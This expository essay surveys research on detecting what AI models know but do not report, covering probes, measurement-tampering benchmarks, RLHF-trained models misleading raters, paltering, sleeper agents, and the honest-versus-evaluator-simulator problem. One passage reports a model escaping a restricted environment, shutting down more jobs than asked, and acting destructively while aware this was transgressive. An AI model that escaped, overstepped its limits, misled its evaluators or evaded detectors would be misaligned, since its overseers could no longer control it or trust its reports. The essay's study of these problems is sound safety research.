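The researchers who studied the quirky models had correct labels for every question they used to fit a probe. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied the situation of the vault's guards, who have correct labels only for the easy cases.

One of their four datasets is a version of the diamond vault written in Python. Each example is a short program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description that should contain the word "Diamond". In a faked success, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, while other lines make the vault report full shine and print "Diamond" whatever it holds. All three measurements are then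 the same as if the diamond were still there.

The training data contains 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never fool all three measurements. It also contains 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real successes and 10% are fakes. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to separate the real successes from the fakes without labels for either. They scored each method by its AUROC for distinguishing real successes from fakes.

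The prediction task gives real and fake successes the same targets. But to predict that a program will print "Diamond" after the robber has emptied the vault, a model has to detect the line that rewrote the description. Similarly, when airplanes and dogs shared one label, the network used different detectors to reach the same output.

Like the guards' labels, the trusted programs alone are not enough to distinguish the diamond from its appearance, so the researchers tried several other methods. One used programs on which the measurements disagree. If the measurements show full shine but no hardness, something has interfered, even if the cause is unknown. The researchers fitted a probe to separate these cases from the trusted ones and hoped it would also classify complete fakes as interference. Another method first removed the direction that separates programs with all-positive measurements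 from the rest, then fitted a probe to the trusted labels. Without that direction, the probe may have to rely on whether the diamond is actually there.

On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary table they list all four as close. On the second dataset, made up of stories in which an AI either earns a target profit or deceives its auditors, the probe for interference did best but was still far from perfect. A probe fitted to the trusted stories ranked fakes above real successes more often than not. On the most realistic dataset, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method made much progress and the simple baselines did better than the probes.

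The models were small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and on the program-correctness dataset they had difficulty even predicting the test results. A method can't recover a distinction the model hasn't learned, so poor results on that dataset are weak evidence about more capable models. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves rather than having a model find it. In the stories, GPT-4 generated both the auditors' findings and the answers treated as true, so the methods were scored on agreement with GPT-4's opinion of an invented plan.

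### Claims and beliefs after training on ratings

Researchers designed the errors that the models in both studies learned, but ratings can also produce errors that nobody designed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training for user satisfaction in a simulated shop. The user asks for a product with some feature, and the model is privately told that the feature is present, told that it is absent, or told nothing. A second language model then judges what the first one claimed about the feature. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

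| What the model had been told | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused or had merely stopped reporting what it knew, the researchers put the same matter to it as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the first word of its answer as its belief. They summarised the relation between belief and claim in a "Bullshit Index":

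index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief, expressed as a probability, and its claim, coded as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is near 0 when the claims follow the beliefs exactly and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that systematically lied, claiming the opposite of what it believed, would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training on ratings raised the index by 0.285.

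The index can rise a lot without any change in the model's beliefs. Suppose a model's belief is 0.9 for half of all statements and 0.1 for the other half, and it claims "true" only for the first half. Then r is 1 and the index is 0. If training teaches it to claim "true" for four fifths of the second half as well, without changing its beliefs, r falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. Liang and colleagues think something like this happened, and that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

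The measure of belief is the weak point, because the probability of a multiple-choice answer is also an output. Training rewarded pleasing sales talk and may not have changed the multiple-choice answers, so the result could show that the model behaves differently in the two formats without showing which of them, if either, reflects a belief. Probes fitted to the activations during the sales talk would be a better test. The task also requires little knowledge, since the model only has to read a table in its prompt.

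The same training made *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, more common and almost twice as harmful to users' decisions. One of the study's examples is praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. A probe that checks each sentence for truth would miss this because every sentence is true.

### Raters misled and a probe that failed

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. People then had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program.

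Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's output after training, but the share that was correct barely changed. They accepted wrong output much more often, with the rate for programs rising from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's activations. They began with a probe that earlier work had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe uses the difference between the model's activations when it outputs a claim to be a helpful AI and when it outputs a denial. They added a more flexible classifier and searched over layers and settings. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent, but the best version was little better than guessing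 on the model trained with the imitation of human judgement.

One explanation is that this model did not represent its programs as wrong. A small model makes unintentional mistakes on hard programming problems, and a reward for passing two simple tests would favour programs that happen to pass them, whether or not the model represented them as faulty. Another explanation is that the probe measured the wrong thing. The sleeper agent has two modes, and a direction for "helpful or not" may have detected which mode it was in rather than flaws in the code. Such a probe would have nothing to detect in a model with only one mode, even if that model represented the flaws in some other way.

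The result doesn't decide between these explanations, but it shows that a probe's success on planted deception is poor evidence that it will work on errors that arise from ordinary training. The same limitation applies to results from the quirky models, whose errors were also planted.

### Right answers among the candidates

A model's output probabilities can also contain information that its answer leaves out. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model answers a factual question wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among its other high-probability candidates. The paper proposes counting a fact as retained if the correct answer is among the top k candidates, and by this measure the models know considerably more than their ordinary accuracy suggests. It also found that prompts which allow "unsure" as an answer can suppress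 correct answers.

How much knowledge this shows depends on k. A model that knew only that the capital of Australia is a large Australian city might put Canberra in its top five without knowing which of the five is right. Interpreting the measure therefore requires comparing how often the right answer appears in the top k with how often equally plausible wrong answers do.

### What forecasters leave out

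Forecasting is a different test because nobody knows the right answer when the model gives its own. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about future events from news articles and states how confident it is. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Eternis, which built the model. They fitted probes to the model's activations to predict whether each forecast would be correct.

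The model was overconfident. Forecasts it gave a 93% probability were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% were right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the model's stated probabilities and 4.4 for the best-calibrated probe.

However, this doesn't show that the activations held information the stated probabilities lacked. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could correct much of the overconfidence without looking inside the model, by replacing every 93% with 70% and every 75% with 44%. A fairer comparison is how well each measure ranks right forecasts above wrong ones, because relabelling doesn't change the ranking. The AUROC, which measures this, was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence.

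The evidence is better for other models. On GLM-4.5-Air, which neither company built, the probe's AUROC was 0.783, against 0.691 for stated confidence. The advantage remained after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed a probability, but on a smaller GLM model it was no longer clear after a similar check. On contest mathematics, a probe on the ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 0.894, against 0.752 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities.

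These probes may still be recognising easy questions. The forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and at most 33% of the time when they did not. The mathematics test pooled four attempts at each of 145 problems from contests of different difficulty, so a probe that detected only how hard a problem was would rank the attempts quite well. Researchers could rule this out by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly fits probes to difficulty, measured as the share of 50 answers to each question that the model gets right. It also steers the model's stated confidence to see whether that can change separately.

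Sarfati and colleagues also looked for influences missing from the forecaster's written reasoning by removing one news article at a time from its prompt. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it would from one run to the next. The probe's reading still changed in these cases, and 78.5% of the time it moved in the same direction as the forecast.

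The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong. They fitted it to predict whether answers were correct, and the model's stated probability estimates the same thing. A probe that only anticipated the number the model was about to write would therefore follow the forecast in the same way. They also measured changes in reasoning by how much the words and characters overlapped, so a trace that changed in one decisive sentence could count as unchanged. When they inserted a misleading article instead, the model usually adopted its claim and openly cited it. The model adopted the claim without any mention in only 12 of 489 questions.

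They made a larger model from the same family answer immediately by closing its reasoning section before it began. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer it most often reached by reasoning, with nearly the same confidence. When the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among its candidates. This differs from what Tao and colleagues found for facts, perhaps because a model can partly memorize a fact during training, but its training data doesn't include the outcomes of future events.

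### Representations that a model could put into words

A model that leaves something unsaid may be able to say it easily, or it may hold the information in a form that it cannot report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, studies this difference. Its method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens picks out the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, and the paper calls the whole set of these representations the J-space.

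Anthropic reports that intervening on the J-space changes how the model performs on tasks that need several reasoning steps it doesn't write out, even though the representations there are smaller in magnitude than others. These representations are also flexible, so once "France" is active, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities.

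If this is right, much of what a model uses to produce text never takes a form it could report. Questioning a model, or rewarding it for candour, might bring out something in the J-space that the model hasn't stated. It is less clear that either would reveal a distinction outside the J-space. If neither does, a probe might be the only way to find it.

The lens selects representations by their connection to words, so it finds what a model is inclined to output. If the word "fake" became active while a model processed a vault's records, the lens alone could not show whether the model had inferred that the diamond was gone or predicted that the user would want that answer.

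The main findings also come from a developer that studied its own model. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of questions they put to one of the researchers, some of which changed the study while it was in progress. This is useful outside scrutiny but not an independent replication. The web article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so at least the basic technique works outside Anthropic.

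### Features that mark an action as rule-breaking

Developers have also looked inside models while they were doing something they should not. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing its tests of the model, covers several incidents with earlier versions. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts these incidents. In one, the model escaped from a restricted environment and then described on public websites how it had done so. In another, a user asked it to stop a single job and it shut down several.

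Anthropic examined such actions with a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, lists feature labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Failure First reports that features for rule violation and concealment were regularly active during these actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of either. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal evidence that the model was considering whether it was being tested. *Section 4a*, another set of notes, adds that the model occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, and that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals.

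In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

At least some of these features may have a simpler explanation. Commands that disable security checks look alike, so a feature could respond to that kind of text regardless of who wrote the command or whether anyone had permitted it. The feature would then represent a property of the text, which pre-training would reward the model for learning, rather than a judgement that the model was breaking a rule. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same task twice, once with permission to disable the check and once without. A feature for rule-breaking should respond much more strongly when the model lacks permission,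 even though the commands are identical.

Anthropic's attribution method estimates which features influence the output, so the evidence goes beyond showing that information can be decoded from the model. But an influence on the output doesn't establish what a feature represents. No outside group appears to have repeated the analysis, which would require access to the model's activations.

These cases also differ from a strictly unscored distinction. If Anthropic's training penalised the rule-breaking it detected, the score depended on whether the model broke rules. If the features' labels are right, the model represented the difference between breaking and following the rules, but it didn't mention that difference and broke the rules anyway.

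### Truth, common belief and the expected answer

Like contrast-consistent search, a probe fitted with labels can track common belief instead of truth, because people write the labels. It might also track the answer that a particular character or evaluator expects.

The quirky models separate truth from the model's next answer, but they do less to separate truth from common belief. Few people would get a sum wrong by raising its first digit by one, so the true answer to the arithmetic questions is also the popular one. The capitals questions are closer to a real misconception, since many people assume that the largest city is the capital, but the models hardly learned Bob's error on them. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, which left almost no gap for a probe to recover.

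*MechELK* also uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models trained on human text tend to repeat falsehoods. A probe that follows popular opinion should fail on many of these, but one that follows what well-informed people would write should pass, because such people wrote the answers.

Researchers can learn more from labels that do not depend on anyone's opinion. In the Python vault, running the program shows whether the diamond is there. In forecasting, the outcome is known only after the model has answered. If a probe ranked right forecasts above wrong ones on equally difficult questions, it could not be repeating an accepted answer, because none existed when the model answered.

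Such labels are available only if someone eventually learns the answer, for example by waiting for an election result or running a program again in a clean environment. For a question that nobody can ever check, researchers must again rely on a probe fitted to other questions, and in the story dataset such a probe scored the fakes higher.

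## Which of two concepts the feedback attaches to

Suppose a language model that checks programs for errors represents both whether a program is correct and whether the engineer who grades the model would call it correct. These two properties agree on nearly every program the engineer can judge. Training could tie the model's answers to either property, or to a mixture of both, and the model would earn about the same reward. The difference appears when the model checks a program with an error that the engineer would miss.

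### How reward could attach to "diamond"

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) gives an unusually detailed, optimistic account of how ordinary reward training might produce an agent that seeks diamonds. Turner presents it as a plausible story with invented details and aims only for an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, even if it also cares about other things.

In the story, the network must have a concept of diamonds before it receives any reward. Turner supposes that it first learns to predict a very large and varied dataset, then to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them.

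The concept must also be active when the agent earns a reward, because reward training mostly strengthens whatever was active at the time. A small model shows how. Suppose the agent approaches an object with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the activation of one concept and each w is the weight that connects this concept to the decision to approach. If the agent approaches the object and receives reward r, a standard policy-gradient method changes each weight by

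η · r · (1 − p) · x

where η is the learning rate. A concept with zero activation gets no credit or blame.

Turner proposes rewarding the agent for approaching diamonds and penalising it for approaching other things, such as sapphires. In this invented calculation, η is 1 and the weights start at zero, so p is 0.5. The agent approaches five objects, and training then applies all the weight changes together.

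| Object approached | Reward | Change for "diamond" | Change for "shiny" | Change for "small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Another diamond | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sapphire | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Large shiny white object | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Small dull object | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Only "diamond" ends up influencing the decision. Turner suggests researchers could sharpen the contrast by checking which features a diamond activates, then arranging the scenes so that only the diamond feature separates rewarded approaches from penalised ones.

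This training also happens before the agent knows that anyone is training it, so it cannot approach diamonds merely to stop its trainers from changing its goals. Later the agent solves harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, and finds a diamond at the end of each one. Turner expects training to keep reinforcing the diamond concept because it already guides the decisions that earn reward, which leaves little gradient to strengthen any rival concept.

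Brown and Young's maze agents provide some support for this last step, since agents trained on two red goals mostly became more attracted to red. But that evidence comes only from the agents' choices, so it doesn't show which internal features received the credit.

### When the trainer makes mistakes

Trainers will sometimes reward the wrong thing. Suppose they reward the agent for approaching a piece of shiny glass that they mistake for a diamond. The agent's diamond concept stays inactive, but the agent also has a concept of "my trainer would call this a diamond". That concept would gain 0.5 from each of the two real diamonds and 0.5 from the glass, for a total of 1.5, while "diamond" would stay at 1.0. Critics of the proposal argue that such errors favour a concept of the labelling process over the intended one, because the labelling process matches the reward even when the trainer is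 wrong.

Turner expects the agent to learn about its training process only after its decisions depend on diamonds. Until then, the concept "my trainer would call this a diamond" has zero activation, so the feedback doesn't strengthen it. Turner also expects a few mistakes to weaken the agent's attachment to diamonds gradually, without replacing it.

The critics reply that the agent doesn't need to understand its trainer, because people's mistakes often follow simple patterns that the agent may already have concepts for. In the example, the glass adds 0.5 to both "shiny" and "small". The agent would then approach a diamond 88% of the time and a sapphire or a piece of glass 73% of the time. More penalties for sapphires could teach it to avoid them, but it wouldn't learn to avoid the glass while the trainer keeps rewarding it for approaching glass.

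How much this matters depends on how concepts compete. If each success adds a fixed amount to a concept's influence, a concept that fits all of 10,000 labels ends up about 1% stronger than one that fits 9,900. If each success multiplies its influence by 1.1, the extra 100 labels make it nearly 14,000 times stronger. Turner expects many concepts to share control, so that a strong diamond concept can survive beside others. The critics think a small advantage could let one concept take over. Neither side had measurements that could show which is right.

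Turner's answer about timing fits a robot that learns in a simulation better than it fits a language model. Pre-training on human writing teaches a model much about what people believe and approve of. Llama 3.1, for example, already distinguished the right answer from the user's opinion before anyone rated its replies. When ratings begin, a concept of the evaluator's opinion may therefore be just as active as a concept of the truth.

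### Whether the attachment lasts

Another critic doubts that the diamond concept would keep guiding the agent's behavior as the agent became more capable. An agent that only walks to diamonds has little need to think. Harder tasks would teach it to think, but they would also reward other aims, such as understanding its surroundings or using its memory efficiently. Turner accepts that such aims would form. The story requires only that so many different tasks end with diamonds that the diamond concept gains more credit than anything else.

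There are also many concepts close to "diamond", including glittering things, cut stones and being near a diamond. Being near a diamond is especially hard to exclude because the proposal rewards the agent for getting close to diamonds, not for making them. Turner hopes an agent that can plan would see that making diamonds is a way to acquire more of them. That would follow if the agent had learned to want more diamonds, but an agent that wanted to be near a diamond could stay where it was.

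The hardest objection is that if an agent can examine its own aims and settle conflicts between them, the strength of an aim during training may be a poor predictor of what the agent eventually pursues. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only slightly uneasy about it may still side with the unease after reflection. Turner answers that an agent that mainly wants diamonds would foresee that abandoning them leads to fewer diamonds, and would reject any plan to abandon them. This is a good reason to expect an agent with a single stable aim to keep it. It is a weaker reason when an agent has several aims that compete in different situations, because the aim that controls the decision about self-change may not be the one that controlled most decisions in training.

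One reader of Turner's post questioned the assumption that early learning has such a lasting influence. In a very large network, each weight moves only slightly, and one training step strengthens every input that would have helped. Such a network might support all the concepts that fit the reward instead of building on whichever came first. The reader also noted that larger networks usually train on more data, which could restore the influence of early learning.

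Turner proposes studying these early stages in smaller systems, and cites experiments in which networks of different designs learned a dataset's examples in much the same order. But learning in a similar order does not guarantee that networks will learn the same goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents differed only in their random seeds, yet some followed the red channel and others the green one.

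### The guarded diamond

Turner's trainers can usually recognise a diamond, so they can show the agent a sapphire and penalise it for approaching. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's guarded vault problem removes that option.

The imagined security system has a predictor, which forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and a planner, which searches for actions that lead to a reassuring video. Those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the theft and the picture, so its activations should contain information about the missing diamond.

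The developers add a reporter, a network that reads these activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, translates the predictor's representation of the diamond into words. Another, the *human simulator*, gives the answer that a person who watched the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people. After a thief leaves the picture behind, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

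A preference for simple reporters might not help. The predictor could represent the vault in terms quite unlike human ones, and translating them could take a more complicated program than imitating a person watching a screen. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe a plausible way for it to produce the human simulator, even if that seems unlikely. Turner's story can be useful without meeting this standard, because he aims only to show that a good outcome is achievable.

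### Honest, truthful and approved answers

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem using causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows connect chance events, an agent's decisions and the utility it receives. The developers can observe only some of the events, so their feedback can depend only on those.

In this framework, an answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if the agent considers it the most probable answer given what it has observed. A football referee may rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee follows them when they are wrong, the decision is honest but not truthful. If another referee wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and overrules a correct report, that decision is also honest but not truthful, this time because the referee's model of the world is wrong.

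If the developers could always check the answer, rewarding truth would also encourage honesty. An agent that assigns a 60% chance to a program being faulty would expect a reward of 0.6 for answering "faulty" and 0.4 for answering "correct". Friedl and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently capable agent, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. This requires the agent's observations to determine the answer with certainty, so the theorem would not apply to the referee with fallible linesmen.

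In practice, the evaluator giving feedback can be wrong. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer its evaluator would approve instead of the answer it estimates is most likely to be true. The human simulator in the vault example is one, but the evaluator could also be a program or another model.

### A code checker and its engineer

Friedl and colleagues use the example of an agent that judges whether programs are correct. Some invented numbers help illustrate their two main theorems. An engineer labels 1,000 training programs, 100 of which contain a subtle error that the engineer always misses but a capable model could find. The model earns one point whenever its answer matches the engineer's label.

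| Programs | Number | Engineer's label | Points for an honest model | Points for an evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 600 | Correct | 600 | 600 |
| Obvious error | 300 | Faulty | 300 | 300 |
| Subtle error | 100 | Correct | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 900 | 1,000 |

The engineer makes *learnable mistakes*, meaning that, from what the agent can see, the engineer's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth. By Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the best possible reward is a dishonest evaluation simulator. The proof is that the agent gets the most reward by matching the evaluator, and a capable agent knows that the evaluator's answer is wrong.

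Random errors do not necessarily have this effect. Suppose the engineer misses 30 of the 100 subtle errors, and the model cannot tell which. The engineer is still more likely to label each of these programs "faulty" than "correct", so an honest model earns 70 points and no consistent answer earns more. If the engineer misses 60, answering "correct" earns 60 points and answering honestly earns 40.

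However, an overall error rate can hide learnable mistakes. If all 30 missed errors are in programs longer than 500 lines, the model can earn all 100 points by learning to answer "correct" when a program with a subtle error is long and "faulty" when it is short.

The theorem assumes that the agent earns the best possible reward, which real training seldom guarantees. If the evaluator missed a subtle error in only one program in 1,000, an honest model would still match 99.9% of the labels. Training might stop there, or the network might never learn such a rare exception. Learnable mistakes push a model towards simulating its evaluator, but if they are rare, training may still produce an honest model.

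If the developers remove the 100 programs with subtle errors, the engineer labels the remaining 900 perfectly, and both the honest model and the evaluation simulator earn 900 points. The two differ only when they are given a program with a subtle error after training. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both goals lead to the same set of best policies on every training distribution. Here the two goals are to report the truth and to match the engineer's labels.

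Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof constructs an agent that always matches the evaluator. This agent performs optimally in training, so the training method does not rule it out.

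This failure is possible, but the theorem does not give its probability. The honest agent also performs optimally in training, so the same method may produce it instead. Perfect feedback alone cannot guarantee which agent the developers get.

### What the theorems leave open

Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers can tell, it might output either one. In Turner's story, developers need not be this uncertain. If gradient descent reliably attaches reward to the concept that is most active early in training, and developers can control which concept that is, they have a reason to expect one agent over the other. The theorem does not rule this out, but it does mean that the reason must come from how networks learn and not from the feedback.

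Experiments on small networks show that training favors one of two equally predictive properties over the other. In Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers, for example, the property that was easier to decode before training was still easier to decode afterwards. Nobody has shown whether truth or the evaluator's opinion is easier for a large language model to use when feedback begins. The answer could depend on the subject matter. Working out a sum may be easier for a model than predicting how a particular person would get it wrong, but predicting a popular opinion about history may be easier than working out what happened.

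The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. In the code example, both must mean the same thing by "correct". Christiano and colleagues worry about a predictor that represents the vault without anything that corresponds neatly to "the diamond". It may be unclear what an honest answer from such a predictor would be. Friedl and colleagues leave this problem aside. They cover only questions about the values of variables, such as whether a program is faulty, and not questions about why it is faulty.

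Other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The evaluator in the basic model understands the world correctly and makes mistakes only because it lacks information. Theorem 5.1 relies on Richens and Everitt's result about causal models, so it applies only when the agent's answer does not change the facts it is asked about. A model that checks code meets this condition unless programmers rewrite the code in response to its answers before anyone grades those answers.

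Economists have found ways to make people reveal what they know, such as auctions in which bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy. These auctions work by rewarding honest bids. Friedl and colleagues point out that a trained model has to remain honest after training, when honest answers may bring no reward.

### Searching for rare exceptions

If a few training cases separate the two goals, developers can make those cases count for more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so running to the corner works almost as well as looking for the cheese.

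Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in 1% of training mazes, and the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may produce this mouse. Now suppose that after training, the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of them by ignoring it. Its average loss is then more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The paper's first theorem generalises this example, showing that rare exceptions leave room for goal misgeneralisation when training maximises average reward only approximately.

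*Minimax regret* replaces the average with the worst case. A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible reward in that maze minus the reward the policy gets. An adversary chooses the mazes where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. Against the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is more than 0.8.

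Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this limits the policy's error. In their basic setting, the mouse can see the whole maze, so an ideal policy has no regret in any maze. A policy whose regret is never more than 0.02 falls at most 0.02 short of the ideal on average, whatever the mixture of mazes. The guarantee covers only mazes the adversary could have chosen.

An adversary that looked only for low rewards might keep choosing mazes where the cheese is so far away that even the best mouse earns almost nothing, and the policy would learn little about the corner. Using regret instead avoids this because regret is also low in such mazes.

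In experiments with grid mazes, ordinary training on random mazes led to goal misgeneralisation, and the regret-based methods were more robust. The more advanced methods failed less often but still failed sometimes. An actual adversary has to estimate regret and search for bad cases, so it can miss some that the perfect adversary in the theorem would find.

The method also needs a correct reward in the exceptional cases. It is clear whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but an engineer who misses a subtle error in a program will give the wrong reward however often the adversary selects that program. Measured by the engineer's labels, the evaluation simulator has no regret, while an honest model has the most regret on the programs the engineer gets wrong. The adversary would therefore select those programs, and training on them would make the model less honest. Minimax regret can separate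 two confounded concepts when exceptions are available, but it can make things worse when the evaluator cannot tell the concepts apart.

### Training predictors to disagree

Another approach is to look for cases that separate the goals without labelling them in advance. Lee, Yao and Finn proposed one version, DivDis, in 2022. It trains several output layers, or heads, on top of one network. Every head has to fit the labelled examples, but training penalises the heads for giving related answers on unlabelled examples from the setting where developers want to use the network. The developers then use a few new labels to choose a head.

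For the code checker, the labelled examples would be the 900 programs that the engineer judged correctly. The unlabelled examples would include programs with subtle errors. Ideally, one head would learn to find errors and another would learn to predict the engineer's judgment. Both would fit all 900 labels, and the programs on which they disagreed would need a closer look.

DivDis uses mutual information to measure how closely two heads' answers are related. Suppose 500 of 1,000 unlabelled programs are correct, 400 have obvious errors and 100 have subtle ones. Two heads that both track the truth share 1 bit of information. A head that tracks the truth and one that tracks the engineer's judgement still share about 0.61 bits, because they disagree only on the 100 programs with subtle errors. The heads could share even less if they also disagreed about programs that are easy to judge. A strong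 penalty on mutual information could therefore lead a head to track something useless, such as program length, instead of the truth or the engineer's judgement.

Later methods changed how the predictors disagree. In 2022, Pagliardini and colleagues trained them one after another, each to fit the labels but disagree with the earlier ones on new data. In 2025, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues trained predictors to disagree on only some of the new examples, which suits cases like the code checker better. They reported competitive results on the measurement-tampering datasets of Roger and colleagues.

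All these methods need new data that include examples on which the two concepts differ. If no unlabelled program has a subtle error, there are no relevant examples on which the heads can disagree. Two heads may also fail to cover all the concepts that fit the labels.

When nobody can determine which head is right, developers can still use the disagreement as a warning. They could accept a program only if every head classifies it as correct, though this would reject some good programs. In the vault, the guards could treat any disagreement about the diamond as a reason to investigate.

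### A few reliable labels and a look inside

Once developers have two candidate predictors, they may need very few labels to choose between them. Suppose a team of specialists examines five programs on which the predictors disagree, and each verdict independently has a 90% chance of being right. If the developers choose the predictor that matches most of the verdicts, they will pick the better one 99% of the time. But if the predictors disagree on only 1% of programs, five programs chosen at random have about a 5% chance of including any disagreement.

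Retraining only the last layer similarly uses reliable labels to give more weight to a feature the network already has. Both methods fail if the new labels contain the same mistakes as the old ones.

Developers could also choose between models by looking at their activations, since two models that give the same 900 answers may compute them differently. Researchers could find the activation patterns for "this program has an error" and "the engineer would approve this program", change one at a time, and see which change alters the model's answer. Friedl and colleagues say their impossibility result applies to training strategies that depend only on behaviour, and they suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

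Turner considers such checks most practical early in training, before an agent is capable enough to interfere with them. Researchers would still have to tell the two traces apart, and truth probes have often failed on kinds of falsehood that were missing from their training data. For the code checker, researchers could insert errors that the engineer misses, so they would know the right answer without relying on the engineer's judgement. Like staged break-ins at the vault, these tests would not cover kinds of error nobody had imagined. Training a model against such an internal detector may make the detector unreliable, because the model can learn to change the activations the detector reads without changing the behaviour developers want to prevent.
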